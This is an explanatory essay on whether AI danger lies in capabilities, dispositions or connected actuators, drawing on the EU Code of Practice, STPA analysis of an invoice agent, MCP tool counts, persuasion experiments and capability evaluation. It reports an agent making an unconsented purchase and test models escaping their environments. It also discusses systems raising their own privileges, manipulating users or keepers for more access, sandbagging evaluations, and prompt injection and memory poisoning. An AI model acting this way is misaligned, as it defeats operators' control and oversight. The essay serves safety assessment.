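# Where the danger of an AI system lies: in its capabilities, its dispositions or the devices it controls

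## The three places to look for the danger

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as writing a letter or planning a delivery route. Many current systems are built around a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a large amount of it. When people call an AI system dangerous, they may mean that it can do harmful things, that it tends to do them, or that somebody has connected it to equipment it can use to do them.

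An invented example helps to separate these meanings. A company puts a language model with no tools in a chat window, where staff ask it about invoices. Months later, the company connects the same model to its bank account and lets it pay suppliers. A contractor then trains the model further, rewarding it for clearing invoices quickly, and the model picks up a habit of skipping the check that the goods arrived.

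When the company connected the bank account, it gave the model somewhere to send the payment orders it could already fill in. Nothing inside the model changed. The contractor's training changed how the model behaves when nobody is giving it detailed instructions. It didn't affect the bank connection or, on the simplest assumption, the model's skill. The company could also have swapped in a far more skilled model that could find flaws in the bank's software. Each change makes a bad payment more likely or more costly, but the repairs differ: disconnect the account, retrain the model, or go back to the weaker one.

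### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers usually define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper that applies safety engineering to the most advanced AI, uses both definitions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues define risk the same way in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The bank connection is a hazard from the day the company makes it, even if no money ever goes astray. A limit of 50 euros per payment lowers the risk, but the hazard remains.

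European documents tend to use the phrase "risk source" instead. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, and notes that some other international standards call essentially the same thing a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises the question of whether a badly specified goal is a hazard by itself, or only in a system that is also superintelligent and scheming. Under the European definition, it counts as a risk source either way, because it need only contribute to harm. How much risk it adds depends on what else the system has. For example, a model that habitually skips checks can do little damage if it can act only through a chat window.

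### Capability, disposition and actuator

A capability is what a system can do when someone sets it to the task and equips it well. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition, on which a system can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model that never attempts a fraud may therefore still be capable of one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, similarly define capability as behaviour under ideal conditions, and warn that a system's ability in realistic conditions may be very different. Bengio and colleagues use a looser definition that requires only performance "in specific conditions". A tester who gives a model poor instructions and no tools learns how it performs under those conditions, but not the limit of what it can do.

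A disposition is what a system tends to do in given circumstances, including things nobody asked for. Evaluators call it a propensity when they measure it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which includes scoring guides for 28 propensities ranging from risk aversion to need for power, distinguishes what a system tends to do from its capabilities, or what it can do. The two can differ. In an example from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a system with high communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion than one would expect from its skills alone.

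Dispositions need not involve motives. A model that makes up a reference when it lacks the answer has a disposition, whether or not it wants anything. Even "alignment", a word that often suggests good intentions, is defined in the glossary of Bengio and colleagues as the propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A model described as aligned could therefore have any level of skill.

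In engineering, an actuator is the part of a machine that moves something. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) uses the word in that sense, with robotic hands as its example, and repeats an earlier claim that only embodied systems can directly cause physical harm. A system without a body can still cause such harm indirectly, for example by sending a command over a network that opens a valve, or by recommending a dose that a nurse then gives. It is therefore more useful to define an actuator as anything through which a system's output changes the world, such as a motor, a payment account, a code interpreter (a program that runs the code a model writes) or a person who follows the system's advice. By this definition, the model in the chat window already had an actuator in the staff who acted on its answers.

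### Access and reach

Access is the set of actuators that people have given a system. Many researchers use the somewhat broader term "affordances". Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* defines affordances as the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world, and explains that they matter because they determine which capabilities the system has the opportunity to express in its current situation. For example, a model may be able to fill in a payment order, but that ability can't affect a bank balance until the model is connected to the bank.

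Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances from permissions, which govern what a system is allowed to do with its affordances. For example, a system might be able to open and read a social media site but lack permission to publish there, or it might have permission to publish but no way to reach the site.

Reach is everything the system can affect, whether or not anyone meant it to. Merely telling a system what it may do does little to limit its reach. Stix and colleagues describe an example involving Operator, an OpenAI agent (a system that takes actions on its own to carry out tasks for a user). A user told Operator only to find the cheapest option, but it also had access to the checkout and made a purchase, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before irreversible actions.

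A system's reach can also grow after it starts work. Stix and colleagues point out that if a company lets a system create cloud accounts and manage credentials, the system can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. They add, more speculatively, that advanced future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. A list of what the operator gave the system is therefore only a starting point, and may omit much of what the system can reach.

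European law uses "reach" in another sense. In *Recital 111* of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the word concerns a model's impact on the internal market. A model with millions of users and no tools could have a long reach in that sense while affecting very little except through the people who read its output.

### The division in the EU Code of Practice

Regulators already sort hazards along these lines. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, models that can do a wide range of tasks. Developers may follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that those who adhere to the Code comply with the law. The underlying rules took effect on 2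 August 2025, and the Commission starts enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns models that pose "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its Appendix 1.3, which appears in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out possible sources of such risk under three headings:

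- The 14 capabilities include offensive cyber capabilities, long-horizon planning and the automation of AI research.
- Among the 10 propensities are a tendency to "hallucinate" (to present false information as fact), discriminatory bias and "power-seeking".
- The 13 "affordances and other systemic risk sources" include access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of people who use the model.

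The last heading, "affordances", covers far more than the model's access and connections. It also includes how easily thieves could steal the model, the balance between attackers and defenders, and the vulnerability of the environment the model might affect.

Several subjects also turn up under more than one heading:

| Subject | As a capability | As a propensity | As an affordance or other source |
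|---|---|---|---|
| Physical systems | Controlling them | | Access to them, including critical infrastructure |
| Tools | Using them, including "computer use" | | Access to them |
| Deception | Being able to deceive | Tending to use capabilities harmfully, for example to deceive | |
| Autonomy | Operating autonomously | | Level of human oversight, for example degree of autonomy |
| Other AI systems | | Colluding or coming into conflict with them | Interactions with them |

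Most of these repetitions make sense, because an accident of this kind requires both the skill to run a pumping station and a live link to one. The row on autonomy is harder to defend, since a model's degree of autonomy could mean its skill at working alone or the freedom its operator allows. The Act has the same ambiguity. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists "the capacity to control physical systems" among the effects of "interaction and tool use", and "capacity" there could mean the skill, the link or both.

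Other frameworks draw the border differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a way to govern AI agents, defines capabilities as the actions a system can take autonomously with the tools and resources it has access to. By that definition, the company's model gained a capability when it got the bank account, whereas by the definition Stix and colleagues use, it gained only an affordance. Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether its capabilities had grown.

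Imagining the system disconnected from the devices it controls settles many such cases. Whatever danger disappears came from its access to those devices. If the danger would return as soon as the system was connected to any similar equipment, part of it also lies in the model's capabilities or dispositions.

### What depends on the answer

There are three simple answers to where the danger of an AI system lies. Evaluators who test whether models can help build weapons tend to place it in the system's capabilities. Researchers who study whether models act as their developers intend more often place it in the system's dispositions. Security engineers, who are used to controlling access, are likely to look for it in the devices the system is connected to.

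The choice of where to look affects what gets tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that assessing certain hazards requires eliciting potentially dangerous capabilities, which means prompting and equipping a model until it shows the most it can do. It also cautions that the worst behaviour found in a test is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could cause. A test of disposition needs nearly the opposite approach, because strong pressure from the tester would hide what the model does when left to itself. Checking the model's connections hardly requires testing the model, since an engineer can begin to trace them from account settings and network diagrams.

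Where lawmakers locate the danger also affects what they restrict. Those who fear ability can set a capability threshold, a level of skill at which a developer must add safeguards. The AI Act leans this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 111* says that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities", and CSET reports that developers must base the risk tiers they define under the Code on capabilities, though they must also examine propensities and affordances. Lawmakers who fear bad dispositions will want changes to training.

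Stix and colleagues prefer to start with deployment, affordances and permissions, because an operator can remove an unnecessary permission today, while researchers have not agreed which capabilities and propensities would lead to a loss of human control, or at what level. They concede that such limits also make a system less useful, and that more capable systems might get around them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, would shift the law's focus from models and their uses to the companies at the frontier, with a company's yearly spending on AI research as one possible trigger for regulation.

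When the company's model pays for goods that never arrived, the blame depends on where the fault lay. If it lay in the model's habit, suspicion falls on the contractor who trained it in. If it lay in the connection, suspicion falls on the company, which gave the model access to the account. The original developer may also be to blame if the model had a dangerous skill that the developer should have found before release. Someone who accepts the tool analogy, which treats AI as an instrument whose purpose comes wholly from its user, may overlook the contractor and the developer and blame the company alone. The Code's chapter applies to providers of models and not to AI systems as such, but it asks those providers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the other software into which a model may be built. Developers are therefore asked to consider connections that other firms will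 often make.

An assessor does best to begin with a system's reach, because the list of things it can affect shows which abilities are worth measuring. The assessor measures those abilities next and may then have to revise the list, since a model that can find software flaws can reach more than its operator gave it access to. The third step is to measure tendency, which is how the system behaves in situations where its reach and ability would let it do damage. The assessor can then check whether a familiar comparison, with a tool or with dual-use goods (goods suited to both beneficial and harmful purposes), fits the system. The last step is to combine the findings to estimate the probability and severity of a harm. No single measurement is enough for this because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, risks emerge from a model's interactions with people, institutions and other technologies as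 well as from the model in isolation.

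## Listing what the system can act on

Long before language models, system-safety engineers argued that software cannot be dangerous by itself. Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software and safety for about 40 years, points out that a program cannot catch fire or explode. It only sends signals, and physical harm follows when a device such as a valve or a weapon responds to them. In one of her examples, engineers took a navigation program that had run safely in the Ariane 4 rocket and reused it in the Ariane 5, which exploded. They could not have shown that the program was safe in the new rocket by studying the program alone.

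Leveson was thinking mainly of machines that injure people by releasing energy, which a mistaken bank transfer does not do. However, *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) counts as a loss anything that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, including damaged property, a ruined reputation or a leak of sensitive information. Under this wider definition, the argument also covers a model that only handles invoices, which can cause a loss only through its actuators.

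Leveson and Thomas also define "hazard" more narrowly than the usual "potential source of harm", as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. A release of radioactive material from a power plant is a hazard because the wind might carry the material to a city. Engineers can prevent the release even though they can't control the wind. States that the system needs to be in to do its job don't count, so an aircraft being in flight is not a hazard, even though it might crash. Similarly, an agent's access to a bank account is not a hazard in this sense if the firm wants the agent to pay bills, but a payment to someone the firm doesn't owe is. The term "hazardous state" distinguishes this narrow sense from the wider one.

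Leveson and Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazardous states and their causes. It covers accidents in which every part works as designed, as well as the part failures that many older methods look for. In one of the handbook's examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and nobody could drive the cars off.

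### STPA on an agent that pays invoices

Suppose the company from the earlier example lets its agent receive invoices by email, compare them with orders and warehouse records, and send payments through the bank. A finance manager sets the rules and reads the reports.

The analysis begins with the losses the company wants to avoid. It might lose money, lose a supplier or leak confidential data. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming causes such as "human error" at this stage, because that narrows the search too early. The analyst then writes down the hazardous states that could lead to these losses:

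- Money goes to someone the company does not owe.
- A valid debt stays unpaid after its due date.
- A supplier's bank details reach an outsider.

Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, for example that money must go only to those the company owes. A further constraint is that if money goes to anyone else, the company must notice and try to recover it.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. The manager sits at the top, the agent below and the bank account at the bottom. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Each controller has a "process model", its picture of the state of whatever it controls. Many accidents begin when that picture is wrong, as when faulty sensor data led software to push down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX. Even a rough diagram can reveal a problem,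 such as an agent that sees bank statements only at night. That agent can't tell whether a payment it sent in the morning went through, so it might pay twice.

An arrow from the manager to the agent means only that the manager can send an instruction. Leveson and Thomas warn that a control structure "does not assume obedience".

In the third step, the analyst takes each command in the diagram and looks for circumstances in which it would produce a hazardous state. There are four types of unsafe control action:

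| Type | Example for the invoice agent | Hazardous state |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't act | The agent sends no payment when a valid invoice falls due | A valid debt stays unpaid |
| The controller acts | The agent sends a payment when the goods have not arrived | Money goes to someone the company does not owe |
| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays into a supplier's "new" account before staff have confirmed the change | Money goes to someone the company does not owe |
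| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent keeps a monthly lease payment running after the lease has ended | Money goes to someone the company does not owe |

Each example includes its circumstances, because a payment that was always unsafe would be left out of the system. The last type applies only to actions with a duration, so its example is a recurring payment. If the bank used separate commands to start and cancel it, the same fault would count as a cancellation sent too late. A spending limit doesn't remove any of the four entries, because STPA is a worst-case method and the limit might fail when the company needs it.

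The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the agent pays for goods that never arrived. The warehouse may record deliveries only once a week, so the agent has to rely on the supplier's paperwork. An outsider may have hidden an instruction in the invoice. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, as evidence that many AI systems don't robustly separate data from instructions. Or the model may have picked up the habit of skipping the check from the contractor's training. The analyst also looks for correct commands that fail after the agent issues them, such as a payment that the bank rejects without notice.

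The contractor's training appears only in this last step, as one of several causes. In Leveson's argument, therefore, a model's dispositions and capabilities can matter, but how much they matter depends on what the model controls.

The results can also be used to set rules outside the model. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to derive safety requirements for agents and enforcing them in software as limits on data flows and on the order in which an agent uses its tools. For the invoice agent, such a rule could block any payment that doesn't follow a successful search of the warehouse records. The rule would work whatever the model's habits, but it wouldn't help if the records were wrong.

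It is less clear how well STPA works for AI in general. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that engineers have traditionally used it where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash. People agree much less about things like a chatbot's political answers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether the accident model behind STPA will be as useful for AI as it has been elsewhere, and cautions that any such model represents a system only partially.

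STPA also lists ways a system could cause harm without estimating their probability, so an assessor will have to look elsewhere for that. Leveson distrusts such estimates for complex systems. In the hundreds of accident reports she has examined, almost every system had an assessment showing that the accident could not or would not happen.

### Code, money, other agents and people

The diagram for the invoice agent shows one obvious actuator, the bank account. Others are easier to miss because they lead to further actuators.

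Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach the files in a user's Google Drive in three ways: through a dedicated Drive tool if the user enables it, through a browser with the user's login, or through a code interpreter with the right access tokens. An operator who removes only the Drive tool leaves the other two routes open.

Money can buy computing power, software or someone's time. An agent that can instruct another agent may be able to use that agent's tools indirectly. Stein points out that many agents run on the same underlying model, so they share any fault in it.

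Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, made a rare attempt to count what agents can act on. The study covers tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein searched public repositories for "MCP servers", the programs that offer these tools, and reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 verified servers with 177,436 tools. A language model then sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

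Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, such as managing computer systems, but finance was a high-stakes field with many of them. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The download figures are rougher than the count of tools. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download data, and a download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent used it. The calculation also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Because software developers are overrepresented in the data, the figures may reflect what people are trying out more than what companies rely on. Even so, the change in the mix of tools is large, and Stein found the same trend among servers from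 registered companies, where the share of action tools rose from 21% to 71%.

Stein argues that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while the agent's tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful action. Stein writes that an agent with only reasoning tools could deceive its users but not act itself. But a deceived user may act for the agent, which weakens the distinction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that in STPA humans may be part of a system's actuation, as well as its sensing and control.

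How well a model can act through people depends partly on how easily it can persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this with 6,923 participants. The researchers, mostly from AISI and Oxford, first asked participants to rate a UK policy position from 0 to 100. Participants then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

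AI moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary online workers did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

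In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Hackenburg and colleagues think its advantage came from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since participants were largely unable to tell which persuaders were making false claims.

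The third experiment found that AI also changed opinions by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

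Among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations had vanished after about four and a half months. The participants had volunteered for online studies and had little to lose. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than approving a large payment or handing over a password. The experiments are good evidence that text alone can change what people do, but they don't show how often a model could talk a trained employee into breaking a rule.

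An agent with money could hire a stranger to make a phone call or collect a parcel, and it may only need to convince the stranger that the pay is real.

### Removing the actuators

If software does harm only through what it controls, the obvious remedy is to disconnect it. This would work well for the invoice agent. The company would have to make the payments itself again, but the agent could still prepare them.

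The same idea appears in an older debate about AI far more capable than people. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined proposals for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. An oracle is attractive because people would stay in charge of every action. They could choose the questions, limit the length of the answers and ignore advice they disliked. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

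The main difficulty with oracles was that somebody has to read their answers. If an engineer builds what an oracle describes, the engineer serves as its actuator, as a motor does for a robot. The oracle might also persuade its keepers to give it more freedom. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI systems influencing the people who audit them, and their results make it harder to treat a text-only system as having no actuators.

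People are much less dependable actuators than motors, though, because they may ask why, check the answer with someone else or forget to act. Confinement keeps much of its value when an oracle has few readers and they can verify its answers independently, but it offers less protection when millions of people take a system's advice and few check it. Slowing the system down would help a little, but the slowed AI in the second experiment was still about as persuasive as a coached elite debater.

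Most firms want something between an oracle and an agent that acts freely. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that a model only propose actions and that a separate mechanism authorise them. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones independent verification. They also warn that human review can exist in name only if the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to refuse. If a manager approves 300 payments in a morning, the agent controls those payments almost directly.

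*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI systems into five levels by how much control people hand over to them. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer has laid out. At the third, it chooses a tool and the inputs to it. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

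Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as a system moves up these levels. Inaccuracy is one of their examples. A model that only produces text may get a fact wrong, one that chooses tools may pick the wrong tool, and one that works in several steps may carry a mistake from one step into the next. They accept that autonomy has benefits, such as more help for people with disabilities, and they favour agents that leave some control with people. They object to fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints".

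The argument draws on earlier research, product descriptions and case studies, not on measurements of how often accidents happen at each level. The levels also give little information about what a system's decisions affect, because they describe who makes them. A model at the second level that chooses whether to open a floodgate could do more damage than a model at the fourth that sorts holiday photographs, so an assessor needs to know both a system's level and what it can act on. Stein separates the two by treating autonomy as dependent on how an operator configures an agent, and the "action space", the set of things the agent can do, as dependent on its tools.

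Mitchell and colleagues' case is strongest at the top level, because an agent that can write and run any code may be able to make new actuators. If it can, no list the operator makes in advance could be complete. Coding agents already routinely write and run programs, so much depends on whether the constraints on them work.

### How inventories go wrong

The limits of a test environment don't always hold. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each reported that models under test had entered the systems of real organisations because of a misconfigured test environment. OpenAI's agents were also under test when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An inventory copied from a test plan lists what the testers meant to connect. To find out what the model can actually reach, an engineer has to examine the running environment and try to make outside connections from it before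 the model starts.

Even an accurate list of connections can be too short, because a single entry may hide many actuators. The invoice agent's list might look like this once somebody has followed each entry outwards:

| On the operator's list | What the agent may be able to affect |
|---|---|
| Payment tool | Anything the account can buy, including a stranger's work |
| Email | Anyone who reads a message and acts on it |
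| Code interpreter | Files, stored passwords and networks open to the host computer |
| Browser | Any website on which someone has left it logged in |
| A second agent | Everything on that agent's own list |
| Memory | Its own behaviour in later sessions |

Memory is the entry an assessor is most likely to leave out. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how an agent can store misleading content from one conversation and later retrieve it as if it were established knowledge. A false note that a supplier "needs no delivery check" could lead to bad payments long after the conversation ended.

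General-purpose tools make the problem worse. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has a fairly clear use and danger, as Stein observes, but a browser can download either a file the user needs or malware. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of MCP downloads over the period Stein studied. If this continues, assessors will learn less from a tool's name. The tool's permissions and stored logins will matter more, as will the skill of the model using it, because a model pursuing a goal may look for ways to reach it that nobody has listed.

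Inventories also go out of date. The number of public tools in Stein's data grew about 36-fold in roughly a year, and 62% of the new servers published in February 2026 showed signs that an AI coding agent had helped create them. The company would need to recheck its list whenever it added a tool, changed a permission or replaced the model, even if the agent's job was still just to pay the invoices.

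## Measuring what the system can do

A list of actuators shows what a model might affect, but not whether the model has the skill to affect it. For example, the invoice agent's code interpreter could run a program that attacks the bank's network. If the model can't write such a program, this attack isn't possible until the company switches to a more skilled model. A test score alone isn't enough to establish what a model can do.

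### What it means for a model to be able to do something

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) defines a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". It reaches this definition by examining the problems with simpler ones. A single success isn't enough to establish a capability, because a program that picked words at random would occasionally produce a correct answer. A single failure doesn't rule one out either, since someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries still has that skill even if poor light leads to a mistake. Similarly, a language model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another.

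Harding and Sharadin reject a view they think most people in machine learning assume in some form, that a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably under some set of conditions. They object that success can be a coincidence. If a tester tells a model to answer "57" whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. A model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, can succeed on every question in much the same way.

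A tester can exclude these cases by asking what would happen if the model tried to add the numbers, but it is hard to say when a model is trying. Harding and Sharadin don't assume that models are agents, so "trying" can't simply mean having an intention. Testers can still look for evidence by changing the numbers, since the answer should change too if the model is adding. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it represents the two numbers and combines them.

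On this definition, a model's refusal to do a task is not evidence that it can't do it. Harding and Sharadin also count only the trained network as the model and treat its prompts, tools and content filters as conditions of the test. Adding a filter therefore changes what users can get out of the model without changing what the model can do.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. This suits developers who want to find a model's weak spots and fix them with further training, since one wrong answer may only reflect an ambiguous question. The definition is riskier for a safety assessor, because a model that refused every request for attack code would show a stable pattern of failure even if it could write the code.

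### The steps of an assessment

An assessment begins with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause harm with the model and how. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides the analysis into the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. For example, a criminal gang (the source) might use a coding agent with internet access (the environment) to find an unknown flaw in payment software that many banks share (the capability).

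Developers of the most advanced models focus on extreme scenarios. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause in the same way without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A firm that wants to know whether its invoice agent could lose 40,000 euros needs the same kind of scenario, but on a much smaller scale.

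The assessor then chooses tasks to stand in for the scenario. Assessors can't attack a working bank, so they might build a copy of its network or ask the model to exploit a flaw that somebody has already found and fixed. Neither test fully matches a real attack. A model asked to exploit a known flaw, for instance, doesn't have to find it first.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to get the model's best performance. They may rewrite the prompt, supply better tools, give the model more time or use a version without refusal training. They also need to let it try more than once. If a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 87% for 100 attempts. An attacker may need only one success, whereas a company using the model to pay its bills needs nearly every attempt to work. Harding and Sharadin accept that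 how reliably a model must succeed to count as having an ability depends on the ability, and that for some harmful abilities a single success may be cause for concern.

Testers then need something to compare the score with. They can give the same tasks to human experts, or compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools. The second method measures "uplift", the difference the model makes. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year matters because people now ordinarily use AI tools, so a comparison with today's tools could make each new model's contribution look small.

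The last step is to add a safety margin, because a test may miss part of what the model can do. If a model fails all of 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Users may also find better prompts or build better tools after release. A developer can allow for both by adding safeguards when it can no longer rule out a dangerous ability.

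### How testers miss an ability

Testers can often detect poor elicitation. If a small change to the prompt or a longer time limit raises the score sharply, the first score reflected the set-up as much as the model. Another sign is that the model does the hard part of a task but fails because it puts the answer in the wrong format. Testers can see this only by reading the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did during the test.

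Transcripts also help when a benchmark has become too easy to separate strong models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts from such benchmarks still contain information about how capable the models are. The most successful method was to have a judge compare transcripts in pairs. The information appeared in the beginning, middle and end of the transcripts, and in some domains it was in the model's reasoning and tool use but not in its messages. An outside evaluator who receives only the messages could therefore miss much of the evidence.

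A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI defines it as an ability and propensity to respond to an evaluation in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. One warning sign would be a model that does worse when a task looks like a safety test than when the same task looks like ordinary work. Another would be a model that fails easy questions but answers harder ones of the same kind, and a third would be abrupt improvement after a little extra training that is unlikely to have taught the skill. None of these signs is conclusive. A model might do worse on one version of a task, for example, because the wording is less clear.

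Some models reveal such plans in their "chain of thought", the reasoning they write out before answering. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) observes that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that omits it. If testers suspect sandbagging, under the framework they should find an elicitation method that overcomes it or assume a conservative upper limit for the model's true ability. A sandbagging model still has the capability it hides, by Harding and Sharadin's definition.

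### The case for starting with capability

A system's abilities limit what anyone can do with it. A model that can't find software flaws won't find them for a criminal or on its own initiative. The assessor therefore doesn't need to know whether the danger will come from a user or from the model's own habits, both of which are hard to predict.

Another advantage of testing for abilities is that developers can do it before release, when they don't yet know which tools other firms will connect to the model. They can also repeat the tests during training and stop the training run if the results are worrying.

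A model also keeps its abilities when it leaves the developer's control. Anyone who steals its weights, the numbers that training produced, or downloads them after the developer releases them freely, can run the model without the company's content filters. They can often train away its refusals too, while keeping most of its skill, and the developer can't take the model back.

These are good reasons to measure capability early, but a low score doesn't prove that a system is safe, since a mediocre model may still control a floodgate. Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that a model may score below the leading models on general tests and still be dangerous because of its specific tendencies, where people use it or how many people do.

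### From dangerous abilities to thresholds

Much of the current practice goes back to *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023). The paper lists abilities that could contribute to extreme harm, including cyberattacks, weapons acquisition and deception, and proposes that developers test for them. It suggests treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. It also calls for tests of what models tend to do, but companies found it easier to build rules around ability.

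OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. The second version defines two levels of capability. A model with High capability could significantly increase existing dangers, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards while still developing it.

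| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can be connected to equipment and make a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
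| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The thresholds depend partly on what the model has access to. The Critical level in biology mentions connecting the model to equipment, and the one in cybersecurity mentions a model with tools. Testers must therefore assume some access before they can measure the ability, though eventual users may not have that access.

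The framework doesn't cover every ability that could do harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company handles persuasion separately, through rules on model behaviour and limits on political campaigning. A model could therefore become much better at changing people's minds without crossing any of the framework's thresholds.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also distinguishes two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, covers help with known weapons, and the higher, CB-2, covers help with novel ones.

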